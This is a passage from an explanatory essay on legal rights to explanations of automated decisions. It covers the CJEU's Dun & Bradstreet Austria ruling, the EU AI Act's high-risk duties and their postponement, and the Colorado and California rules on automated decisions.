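In the European Union, people can already demand an explanation of decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered a mobile phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles people to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. It may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against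 the person's interest in an explanation.

The better notice to the cleaner would probably meet this standard. But under the GDPR she would have to ask for the explanation, and she might have no right to it if a referee had taken a real part in the decision.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data, document it and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The authority that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months, which is a short time when a debt may go back years. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states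 agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that decides whether people must repay benefits would therefore be high-risk if it used a learned model or a language model, but a rule-based program that sent out the same wrong bills would probably fall outside the Act. Robodebt needed only division, which suggests that this distinction is a poor basis for deciding which programs the Act covers.

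Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that begins on 1 January 2027. Organisations covered by the new law must tell people when they use AI in such decisions. After an adverse decision, they must explain the AI's role and let the person correct wrong data and ask for human review.

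Businesses must comply with the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions from the same date. The rules cover businesses that use a program to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The business must give notice beforehand and, on request, explain how the program reached its result. It must also let people opt out or, in many cases, let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years. The privacy agency's rules do not bind public agencies, so a Californian who loses food aid because of a county's program still has to rely on the older law of notices and hearings, as the man in San Diego did.
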